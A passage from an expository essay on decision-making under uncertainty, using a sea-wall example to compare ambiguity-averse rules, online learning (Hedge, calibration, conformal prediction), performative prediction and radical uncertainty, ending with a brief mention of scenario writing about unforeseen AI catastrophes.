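The last sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they diverge. A high θ penalises departures from *q* heavily, so it represents strong trust in the model. If the town measures utility as minus the cost in millions, each wall's score, expressed as a cost, is θ × log(Σ *q*(*s*) × exp(cost/θ)). With a reference probability of 0.1 for a severe rise, the scores are as follows.

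| Trust in the model | Low wall | High wall | Wall in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 100 | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| θ = 20 | 56 | 50 | 35 |
| θ = 5 | 88 | 50 | 58 |

As trust in the model falls, the best choice moves from the low wall to the staged wall and then to the high one. With θ at 20, the imagined opponent raises the chance of a severe rise to 0.91 against the low wall but only to 0.58 against the staged wall, because a severe rise would do less damage there. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that when the options contain no lotteries with known odds, this rule gives the same ranking as a Bayesian who accepts *q* and particularly dislikes large losses. So an observer who saw only which wall the town built could not tell whether the council doubted its model or feared a large loss.

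### Leaving options unranked

The economist Truman Bewley dropped Savage's assumption that a person can rank any two options. In his model, a person has a set of priors and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior in the set. If neither option meets this test, she cannot compare them, and she keeps what she has or follows her existing plan.

With a range from 0.1 to 0.7, which of any two walls is cheaper depends on the probability, so Bewley's council would keep to its existing plan. If the range ran only from 0.05 to 0.4, the low and staged walls would both be cheaper than the high wall at every probability in it, and the council could rule out the high wall without choosing between the other two. This partial ranking describes the undecided councillor better than a complete ranking does. However, keeping to the existing plan by default gives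 considerable power to whoever drew it up.

### Choosing the smallest regret

A council could also minimise the largest regret it might face. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state. Savage discussed this rule in 1951, before he published his theory of personal probability. The largest regret of option *a* is

R(*a*) = max over *s* of [max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)]

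where *b* runs through all the options. After a mild rise the cheapest wall would have been the low one, at 10 million, and after a severe rise the high one, at 50 million.

| Option | Regret after a mild rise | Regret after a severe rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| High wall | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wall in stages | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The staged wall has the smallest maximum regret, so the council builds in stages. This calculation uses no probabilities. If the council instead compares expected costs across the range from 0.1 to 0.7, the largest shortfalls are 23 million for the low wall, 31 million for the high wall and 6 million for the staged wall, so it still builds in stages. Maxmin led to the high wall because that rule depends only on expected costs at a probability of 0.7, where the high wall costs 5 million less than the staged wall. Regret also takes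 in the probability of 0.1, where the high wall costs 25 million more.

Regret also has a drawback, because it depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes moving the seafront inland for 120 million, of which the government would refund 100 million after a severe rise. The lowest possible cost after a severe rise falls from 50 million to 20 million, so the largest regret becomes 80 million for the low wall, 40 million for the high wall, 50 million for the staged wall and 110 million for moving. To minimise its largest regret, the council would now switch from the staged wall to the high wall, even though it rejects the proposal to move.

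### Ranges inside algorithms

Ordinary training gives every old case the same weight. In distributionally robust optimisation, the training program looks for the predictor that does best under the least favourable weighting within a permitted set:

minimise over *f* the maximum over *Q* in *C* of E_Q[loss(*f*)]

where *f* is a predictor, *Q* is a way of weighting the cases, and E_Q is the average under those weights. This is maxmin with losses in place of utilities.

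Suppose 90 per cent of a bank's old loans went to salaried applicants and 10 per cent to the self-employed. One predictor has an average error of 0.05 on the salaried and 0.35 on the self-employed, and a second has 0.08 and 0.15. On the old mix their overall averages are 0.08 and 0.087, so ordinary training selects the first, which does badly on the self-employed. If the designer allows the self-employed share to lie anywhere between 10 and 40 per cent, the worst averages are 0.17 and 0.108, and training to minimise the worst average selects the second. Hansen and Sargent's penalty can replace the fixed limits. The program then weights each loan in proportion to exp(loss/θ), so that badly predicted loans count for more.

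Reweighting the old loans protects the bank against a distribution shift in which familiar kinds of applicant become more or less common. It cannot give weight to a kind of applicant missing from the records. It also has no effect on a predictor flexible enough to fit every old loan perfectly, because every error is then zero and so is any weighted average of them. The designer has to limit that flexibility or measure the errors on loans left out of training.

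Other researchers have programs report a range of probabilities. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) describe the usual method, in which engineers train several predictors and treat their outputs as a set of priors, called a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. If three predictors put an applicant's chance of default at 0.06, 0.08 and 0.13, the bank's expected gain from lending 1,000 is 40, 20 or −30. A bank that averages the three probabilities uses 0.09 and lends. Under maxmin it refuses, because the lowest expected gain from lending is −30 and the gain from refusing is zero.

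Chau and colleagues measure the gap between the lower and upper probabilities and use it to decide which cases a program should decline to classify. They report that their measure performs well against established ones, and better where the older methods have difficulty with many classes.

Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, built a neural network that can assign belief to a group of labels, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them. Ten labels form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only some of them. In one test, Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3 by up to 90 degrees either way. The network's uncertainty stayed low for rotations of up to 30 degrees and was high beyond that. A designer would want this behaviour, but the test measured uncertainty by how evenly the network spread its final probabilities over the digits, which an ordinary classifier can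 also report. The width of the credal set gave separate information. The sets were narrow on familiar photographs, while on images from other collections their width varied and was less closely tied to the network's confidence.

A narrow range of probabilities can still be wrong. Several predictors trained on the same records can produce similar estimates that are all wrong, because they all lack whatever information is missing from those records.

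### Who sets the range

The urn's description fixes the range for black at 0 to 2/3, but nothing comparable fixes the range for a coastline. Under maxmin the town builds the high wall only if the top of its range is above 0.6. If its engineers discard the study that gives 0.7, and the next highest estimate is 0.55, the worst-case costs become 59.5, 50 and 47.5 million for the low, high and staged walls, and the town builds in stages. For a Bayesian who had given that study a small weight, removing it would barely change the probability. Bayesians add that someone who cannot justify a single number will have trouble justifying two exact endpoints.

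Ambiguity theorists can reply that ruling out a probability takes less evidence than singling one out, and that the council can test how its choice changes as the range widens. However, their models do not fully separate a person's evidence from her caution. Machina and Siniscalchi discuss a version of maxmin that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Someone who puts two thirds of the weight on the worst case and considers every possible urn ranks all bets exactly as a pure maxmin chooser would if he considered only urns with 20 to 40 black balls. An observer who saw only the bets could not tell whether the person had a wide range and moderate caution or a narrower range and complete caution.

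Complete caution can be expensive. If the chance of a severe rise is really 0.1, the high wall costs the town 31 million more on average than the low one. The town can reduce this cost by narrowing the range, using the smooth model or minimising regret, but it then needs a reason to choose one of these over the others.

### When new information arrives

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that the usual urn choices look sensible only if the bettor learns nothing between decisions. Suppose she will hear whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, she wins 100. If it is not, she must bet on red or black. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so its minimum chance of winning is 2/3. The minimum for a plan to bet on red is 1/3, so under maxmin she plans to bet on black.

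She then hears that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each prior by Bayes's theorem, the chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Her worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 on red and 0 on black, so she abandons her plan and bets on red. If she had foreseen this, she would have paid to avoid hearing the news and to commit to black. A Bayesian who can ignore information never pays to avoid it in a problem like this.

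She could instead force herself to keep to her plan. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main example, she must buy the payment on yellow in advance, for a fee she cannot recover. Her best plan is to bet on black if she has paid the fee and on red if she has not. Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the fee and the payment on yellow are irrelevant, yet her choice between red and black still depends on whether she paid. Economists teach students to ignore such sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, by which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the analysis to her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect people to be embarrassed by these consequences.

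They attribute the urn choices to a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds. A wary person avoids the bet on black because the experimenter could have left black balls out. They consider this caution a mistake in an experiment where nobody can manipulate the odds. The explanation is plausible for urns, but it does not settle what a town should do when its scientists disagree and nobody is trying to cheat it.

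*Economics and Philosophy* devoted a special issue to the debate that followed this critique in 2009. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied that consistency is only part of rationality. A person also needs reasons for her beliefs, and when she has no information that supports a particular prior, they think it can be more rational to admit this than to adopt an arbitrary one and apply it consistently. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories had not shown the urn choices to be rational. He argued that people facing ambiguity should aim for a choice that holds up under many priors, which is different from avoiding ambiguity, and that such a choice properly depends on the other options available. If so, the council that changed walls after hearing the proposal to move the seafront has not necessarily made a mistake.

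Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that their critique does not apply to Bewley's model or minimax regret. The difficulty about later decisions remains for the other rules. If the town builds its wall in stages, the council must decide again once it has more tide records. If it updates each prior in its range separately, it may then reject the extension it had planned.

### The list of states stays fixed

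Even the widest range of probabilities covers only the states that the council has listed. If the council allows the probability of a severe rise to be anything from 0 to 1, every prior still gives the ground sinking a probability of zero. The council could add the Bayesians' catch-all state and let its probability vary, but it would still have to guess what each wall would cost in that state. To use minimax regret, it would also need the cost of the best option in that state, which may be a flood defence that nobody has invented.

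## The view that algorithms can learn without knowing the probabilities

Learning theorists, who study what programs can learn from data, argue that a program needs no probabilities at the start, not even a range of them, when it makes a repeated decision such as whether to close a town's harbour gates, rather than a one-off decision such as whether to build a sea wall. After each round, the program finds out how well every option would have done and moves towards the options that have done well. The guarantee on its performance holds for any sequence of events, even one designed by an opponent to defeat it.

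### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose the harbour master subscribes to ten tide-forecasting services and follows one of them each day. In the evening he scores every service with a loss between 0, if its advice would have caused no trouble, and 1, for the worst day the harbour can have. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the Hedge algorithm in 1997, building on work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. It would choose for him as follows:

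1. Give every service a weight of 1.
2. Each morning, draw a service at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. Each evening, multiply every service's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.

With three services and a learning rate of 0.69, a loss of 1 halves a weight and a loss of 0 leaves it alone.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
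| Starting weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss on day 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after day 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss on day 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight after day 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of selection on day 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

A harbour master who already trusts one service can give it a larger starting weight, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) compares to a prior. The guarantee also holds if he starts with equal weights.

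The guarantee concerns total regret, which here means the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single service that did best over the whole period. With *N* options, *T* rounds and a learning rate of √(8 ln *N* / *T*), the expected total regret is at most

√((*T*/2) × ln *N*)

For ten services and 1,000 days this is about 34, or 0.034 a day. The learning rate is then about 0.136, so even a loss of 1 reduces a weight by only 13 per cent.

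The proof tracks the sum of the weights. The sum is always at least the best service's own weight, which is exp(−η × its total loss). But the sum also shrinks on every day when Hedge's expected loss is large, because the services with most of the weight are then doing badly. Combining these two facts shows that the total regret is at most ln *N*/η + η*T*/8. A low learning rate makes the first term large because the algorithm is slow to leave bad services, and a high one makes the second term large because it overreacts to single days. The tuned rate makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each in the example.

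The random draw protects the harbour master against an opponent. If he always followed the service with the highest weight, an opponent who knew this could give that service a loss of 1 each day and the other nine a loss of 0. After 1,000 days he would have lost 1,000. The ten services' losses would also total 1,000, so the best service would have lost 100 at most. When he draws at random, the opponent may know all the weights but has to set the losses before seeing the draw.

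Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, constructed opponents that make Hedge's regret as large as the bound allows, so no analysis of Hedge can prove a smaller one. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) states that no other algorithm can improve the rate at which worst-case regret grows with *T* and *N*, although on easier data the regret of some methods stops growing.

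For a single round with ten options, the regret bound is 1.07. Regret cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless for a one-off choice. A council building one wall still needs minimax regret or another rule for single decisions.

### What the guarantee compares

Hedge's third step resembles a Bayesian update, with exp(−η × loss) in place of the probability of the evidence. The two are identical if each service states a probability for a flood, its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and η is 1. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes an algorithm whose total regret for this kind of loss never exceeds ln *N*. With ten services, the limit is about 2.3, however many days pass. Learning theorists and Bayesians may therefore do the same calculations, but the learning theorists' result does not assume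 that any of the ten services is right.

The guarantee is also weak if all ten services are bad. Suppose there are only two services, and one is right on odd days and the other on even days. Each has an average loss of 0.5, so Hedge is guaranteed an average loss of no more than about 0.5, although alternating between them would lose nothing. The harbour master can add "alternate" as a third option, which raises the bound only slightly because it depends on the logarithm of *N*, but he has to think of it first. Perdomo and Recht stress that such predictions are only as good as the baseline they are compared with, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will be good.

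### Calibration without knowledge

An earlier test of probabilities was whether they add up to the number of events that occur. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can pass it by giving a 100 per cent chance of rain if it rained yesterday and 0 per cent if it did not. After 1,000 days the forecasts add up to the number of rainy days, give or take one, because each day's forecast is the previous day's result. If wet and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first day is completely wrong.

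A stricter test examines each forecast value separately. It should rain on 30 per cent of the days when the forecast was 30 per cent, and likewise for every other value. An opponent who controls the weather can make a forecaster who announces a definite number each day fail this test, by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeping it dry otherwise.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses at random can pass the stricter test on any sequence. Foster later gave a simpler argument, in which the forecaster uses only the values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each value, she keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than that forecast implied. If any value's tally is zero, she announces that value. Otherwise the tally at 0 per cent must be positive, since the number of rainy days can't be below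 zero, and the tally at 100 per cent must be negative. The tally must therefore change from positive to negative between two neighbouring values.

Suppose the tally stands at +3 for 40 per cent and −1 for 50 per cent. The forecaster announces 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4, so that 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. An opponent who must choose the weather before the draw cannot make both tallies worse at once, apart from a small error due to the gap between the two values. A finer set of values reduces this error. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

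A long, well-calibrated record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters when wet and dry days alternate. One forecasts a 100 per cent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one, and the other forecasts 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors are 0 and 0.25. To tell which forecaster knows more, a user has to check how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

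The forecasts can still be useful to someone who acts on them. Perdomo and Recht show that if a forecaster corrects suitable running totals, a user can treat each forecast as the true probability and choose the best action for it. If no outcome changes the loss from any action by more than 1, and the losses satisfy a continuity condition, the user's total regret over *T* rounds against the best fixed action is at most 2√(2*T*), or about 89 over 1,000 rounds. This bound is weaker than Hedge's for ten options, but it holds for any number of actions.

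### Intervals that correct themselves

A harbour master may prefer an interval to a probability, such as a range of heights that will contain tomorrow's tide nine times out of ten. Statisticians can build such an interval around any forecaster's predictions with a method called conformal prediction. In its basic form, they take 99 past errors, rank them by size, and extend the interval on each side of the new prediction by the 90th smallest. If the past days and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The interval therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the tide. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

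Exchangeability fails if the sea is rising. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced it with a correction after each day. The program keeps a working miss rate, *a*, which starts at the target of 0.1, and builds each day's interval as though it wanted to miss that often. It then sets

new *a* = old *a* + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the tide fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers *a* by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. If *a* falls below 0, the interval covers every possible height and cannot miss, and if *a* rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. The working rate therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05. Since it cannot drift far, hits and misses have to balance. After 1,000 days the share of misses must be between 8.1 and 10.3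 per cent, whatever produced the tides.

This is an average over the whole period, so on its own it guarantees very little about any particular day. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster could easily meet a similar target without using any tide data. If asked for a height that the water will stay below on 90 per cent of days, she can name an impossibly high one on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. Researchers have responded with stronger requirements. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès bound the error over shorter periods. Perdomo and Recht require the right coverage within chosen groups of cases, including groups defined by the forecast itself, which rules out the forecaster's strategy.

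### Options, losses and mistakes

Hedge compares only the options on its list, so it can't give weight to a flood defence that nobody listed. It also needs to be told every evening what each option would have lost, including the nine services that the harbour master did not follow. A bank can't supply this information for an applicant it refuses, because it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

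In bandit problems, named after slot machines, an algorithm sees only the loss of the option it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes several bandit algorithms that use Hedge as a component. The usual method divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that option. If an option has a 10 per cent chance of selection and a loss of 0.5, the program records a loss of 5 when it chooses the option and 0 when it does not, so the average is still 0.5. These estimates vary widely, and the regret bound for a standard version is √(2*TN* ln *N*), provided the losses do not depend on earlier choices. For ten options and 1,000 rounds that is about 215 instead of 34. The method also needs every option to keep some chance of selection, so the bank would sometimes have to lend to people it expects to default.

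The losses must have a known limit too. If the worst day at the harbour costs 100 million, a regret of 34 over 1,000 days means 3.4 billion. A national insurer may find that acceptable, but a town that a flood destroys on the third day cannot benefit from better predictions over the remaining 997.

A less obvious difficulty arises when today's choice affects tomorrow's losses. Suppose a fishing fleet chooses a heavy or a light catch each season. A heavy catch depletes the stock for the next season, while a light catch lets it recover.

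| Loss in a season | Heavy catch | Light catch |
|---|---|---|
| Full stock | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Depleted stock | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A fleet that fishes heavily for 20 seasons loses 0.1 in the first season and 0.8 in each of the other 19, a total of 15.3. Light fishing at the same stock levels would have lost 17.4, so the fleet has no regret by the ordinary measure. But if it had fished lightly from the start, the stock would have stayed full and the fleet would have lost only 6.

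In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed measuring *policy regret*, which compares the learner's losses with those it would have had by choosing the other option every time. The fleet's policy regret is 9.3. They proved that an algorithm can keep average policy regret close to zero in the long run if the effects of a choice disappear after a fixed number of rounds. No algorithm can guarantee this if an early choice can change the losses for ever, because a program may have to try a ruinous option to discover that it is ruinous, and it cannot then undo the damage.

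### When the forecast changes the outcome

Many forecasts about people change what those people do. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose an election forecast can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the candidate's share of the vote depends on it. The share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100, so if it changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the share it produces.

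They showed that such a forecast exists, but gave no practical way to find it. Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model on the latest records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when this works. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a video platform forecasts each new video's audience, in thousands, and displays videos with high forecasts more prominently. The audience then averages 10 + *e* × forecast, where *e* is the strength of the forecast's effect on the audience. Each week engineers retrain the model so that its new forecast equals the average audience that the old forecast produced.

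| Times retrained | Forecast if *e* = 0.5 | Forecast if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

When *e* is 0.5, a forecast of 20 would come true, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20, so the forecast settles there. When *e* is 1.2, the only forecast that would come true is −50, and each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from −50 by 1.2. In practice the platform would eventually run out of viewers, and the formula would stop applying.

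Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the model's loss rises around its minimum. For squared error in this example, *e* must be below 1. They also showed that retraining can fail when one of their conditions does not hold. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 for ever.

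Effects too strong for this theorem may be common. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that a model's influence in real settings is often too large to treat as a small disturbance, and proposes penalising large forecasts during training. If the penalty is δ times the square of the forecast, each retraining gives (10 + *e* × old forecast)/(1 + δ), which settles whenever 1 + δ is greater than *e*. With *e* at 1.2 and δ at 0.5, the forecast settles at 33.3. The audience is then 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50, so the forecast stays a third below the actual audience.

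The penalised forecasts can still rank videos correctly because they remain proportional to each video's own appeal, which Hardt calls the stable signal. A video that would attract 20,000 viewers without promotion, twice as many as the first, gets a forecast of 66.7. Engineers can also calculate *e* from three successive forecasts, which in the table gives (36.4 − 22)/(22 − 10) = 1.2. These results hold only if the effect follows the assumed straight line, and the calculation of *e* also fails if the effect changes from week to week.

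### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

A forecast is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is *best*, or performatively optimal, if its error on the data it produces is no higher than any other forecast's would be on the data that forecast produces. In the video example, the stable forecast and the best forecast are both 20, provided the forecast does not affect how widely audiences vary around their average.

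The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest expected error can differ when the outcome is a yes or no. Suppose teachers see a forecast of each pupil's chance of passing an exam and give more attention to pupils with high forecasts, so that the actual chance is 0.5 + 0.2 × forecast. The stable forecast, which equals the chance it produces, is 0.625. A forecast of 0.667 has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.2333 against 0.2344, although only 63.3 per cent of these pupils then pass. The higher forecast overstates the chance of passing, but it makes passing more common and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning.

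The gap can be much larger. Suppose a bank's chance of failing equals the chance a respected forecaster announces, because depositors use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Every forecast is then calibrated. A forecast of 50 per cent doesn't help anyone tell which banks will fail, while forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent always come true. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer saving the bank to destroying it, which is a fault in the objective function rather than the forecasting.

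In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when people's reactions jump suddenly, as long as outcomes stay within known limits. His method builds on the same kind of error correction as Foster and Vohra's result. He also proved that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when other predictions would have done far better. His work therefore answers Morgenstern, but only by a low standard for a correct forecast.

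Engineers can check that a forecast is stable using only the data it has already produced, but to check that it is best, they need to know how people would have reacted to other forecasts. They can try some of these, but each trial changes the people they are trying to learn about. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the engineers draw false conclusions from their own data. The paper illustrates its results with real data on assigning people to job training.

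### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they used statistical models to choose policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust their expectations. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms might come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, leaving unemployment where it was. Perdomo considers the question of performative forecasts central to this critique. The government's old data describe how people behaved under the old policy, just as a platform's records describe how viewers reacted to the old forecasts.

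Lucas's followers tried to model what they thought a policy would leave unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Hardt's theory relies on a stable signal in a similar way. Both approaches depend on correctly identifying what stays the same.

Much of the work on performative prediction is mathematical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula. A well-known case from an actual market is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied its use in Chicago, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites their finding that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Prices fitted the formula poorly when it appeared in 1973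 and moved closer to it as traders adopted it. Lower trading costs also brought the market nearer to the model's assumptions, so the traders' use of the formula only partly explains the better fit. After the stock market crash of October 1987, traders began charging more for protection against large falls than the formula implied, and the earlier close fit did not return.

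## The view that some futures cannot be listed in advance

Traders who used the Black–Scholes–Merton formula before October 1987 could have listed a crash as a possibility, even if they misjudged its probability. Some economists and philosophers are more concerned with events that nobody has listed. They argue that people often face radical uncertainty, and that nobody can estimate how likely or how harmful an event is without having thought of it. Savage, whose theorem Bayesians use to give every event a probability, held part of this view.

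### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who follows the first surveys everything that might result from each option before choosing, while a person who follows the second leaves part of the problem for later. Savage's decision theory describes the first person, and he called a problem a small world if she can complete her survey. He thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to survey completely. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world.

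Binmore describes what someone must do to make her beliefs as consistent as Savage requires. She starts with hunches, asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events, and adjusts her answers until they fit together. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a severe rise in sea level at 0.1, and expects that five years of very high tides would raise her estimate to 0.5. If she also thinks that such a tide is three times as likely when a severe rise is coming, Bayes's theorem gives 0.96 instead. She has to change one of the three figures, for example by lowering the factor of three to about 1.55.

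On this reading, the decision-maker works out her prior last, and Bayes's theorem merely saves her from remembering all her other conclusions. Modern Bayesians instead begin with the prior. Binmore doesn't object to this when a similar prior has worked well in similar problems. But he compares using Savage's theory everywhere to expecting the angles of every triangle on the earth's surface to add up to 180 degrees, which is nearly true for triangles the size of a field but not for those the size of an ocean.

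A world can be too large to survey for two reasons. One is that there are too many possibilities to examine, as in chess, where the rules determine every legal position. A faster computer helps here because it can examine more of them. The other is that a possibility may be missing from the list, as can happen when a town lists its possible futures, and searching the same list faster will not find it.

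### Shackle's alternative to probability

The English economist George Shackle wanted a measure of belief that did not need a complete list of possibilities. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a person who thinks of a new possibility has to take its probability from the others. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), Shackle proposed asking how surprised that person would be if an event happened. Zero means she considers the event perfectly possible, and the top of the scale means she considers it impossible.

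Suppose an engineer rates surprise from 0 to 10 and gives a mild rise 0 and a severe rise 4. If a colleague mentions that groundwater might rise beneath the wall, she can give that a 3 without changing the other two scores. Unlike a probability of 1, a surprise of 0 can be given to several rival possibilities at once.

Shackle was especially interested in decisions that destroy the conditions in which they were made. Napoleon could not fight Waterloo a hundred times to find out how often he would win. Shackle thought that in such cases people compare options by the one gain and the one loss that most hold their attention, given how large and how surprising each is. This method ignores all the outcomes in between. If two walls have the same striking gain and loss, they rank equally even if one is much cheaper in ordinary years. The town also needs to know what groundwater would cost, and it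 cannot learn that from a surprise rating of 3.

### Puzzles, mysteries and the wheel

Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They borrowed a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the American intelligence expert Gregory Treverton. A puzzle has clear rules and a correct answer that people can recognise when they find it. Sending a probe to Mercury was a puzzle, because the planets follow known equations whatever anyone believes about them. A mystery is vaguely defined and may never have a definite answer. Whether a seaside town will still be worth defending in 2100 is a mystery, because it depends on how people will want to live, which cannot be worked out from tide measurements.

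Kay and King advise people facing a mystery to begin by asking "what is going on here?" The next steps are to describe a realistic course of events, which Kay and King call a reference narrative, and to consider what might disrupt it.

Their best-known example is the wheel. Before it was invented, nobody could discuss how likely its invention was, and afterwards the invention was no longer uncertain. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes their argument: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." The philosopher Karl Popper had argued similarly in the 1950s that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could would already have the knowledge.

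The argument is sound for a full description of an invention, but it does not rule out giving a probability to what an invention would achieve. Someone dragging stones could have wondered whether a way to halve the work would be found in her lifetime, and investors today bet on a cure for a disease before anyone has found the molecule. The town can therefore give a probability to a cheaper flood defence being invented within thirty years, but it cannot say what that defence would cost to build or whether it would need the land where the council is about to build a wall.

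### A column with no costs

A rising sea can push up the groundwater beneath coastal land, and that water may then surface behind a sea wall. Suppose this would do 100 million of damage whichever wall the town had built. The third column below is the Bayesians' catch-all, and the fourth is what the council would write if someone thought of groundwater. Costs are in millions.

| Option | Mild rise | Severe rise | Something else | Groundwater rises |
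|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | ? | 110 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | ? | 150 |
| Wall in stages | 20 | 70 | ? | 120 |

The council can give "something else" a probability, but expected cost, maxmin and minimax regret all need a number in place of each question mark.

Bayesians answer that the council has to build something anyway, so it might as well write down a rough guess. This works when any reasonable guess would lead to the same choice, but here the guess can change it. If the council gives the catch-all a probability of 0.02, it should switch from the low wall to the staged one only for a difference above the 294 million calculated earlier, and no figure in the table is that large. If it gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2, a difference of 24 million is enough. The council therefore needs some reason to prefer 0.02 to 0.2.

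*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an online essay about how people discuss unprecedented events, suggests that a person can judge how much her model leaves out by how long she has thought about the subject and how many of her predictions have succeeded. A national agency could use its records. If 30 of its last 200 coastal projects had costs that nobody had listed, it could defend giving the catch-all a probability of 0.15 and filling the blank cells with the average unexpected cost. The agency can use these figures to set money aside, but they help the town choose between walls only if earlier surprises were worse for one kind of wall than for another.

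Even correct estimates can leave out the best option. Suppose the town could prevent all the groundwater damage by laying drains while building the wall, for 1 million. If the chance of groundwater rising is 0.02, the drains save 2 million on average, so the council should lay them. But a council whose last column is headed "something else" has no reason to think of drains, even if it has the right probability and cost for every wall. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* concedes more generally that possibilities people cannot conceive of are hard to act on.

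Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think advanced AI could cause many catastrophes that nobody has yet imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, they propose describing these one scenario at a time, following an exercise in which the American government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb. The instructions specified a street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the wind direction. One group would write scenarios in this much detail, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each.

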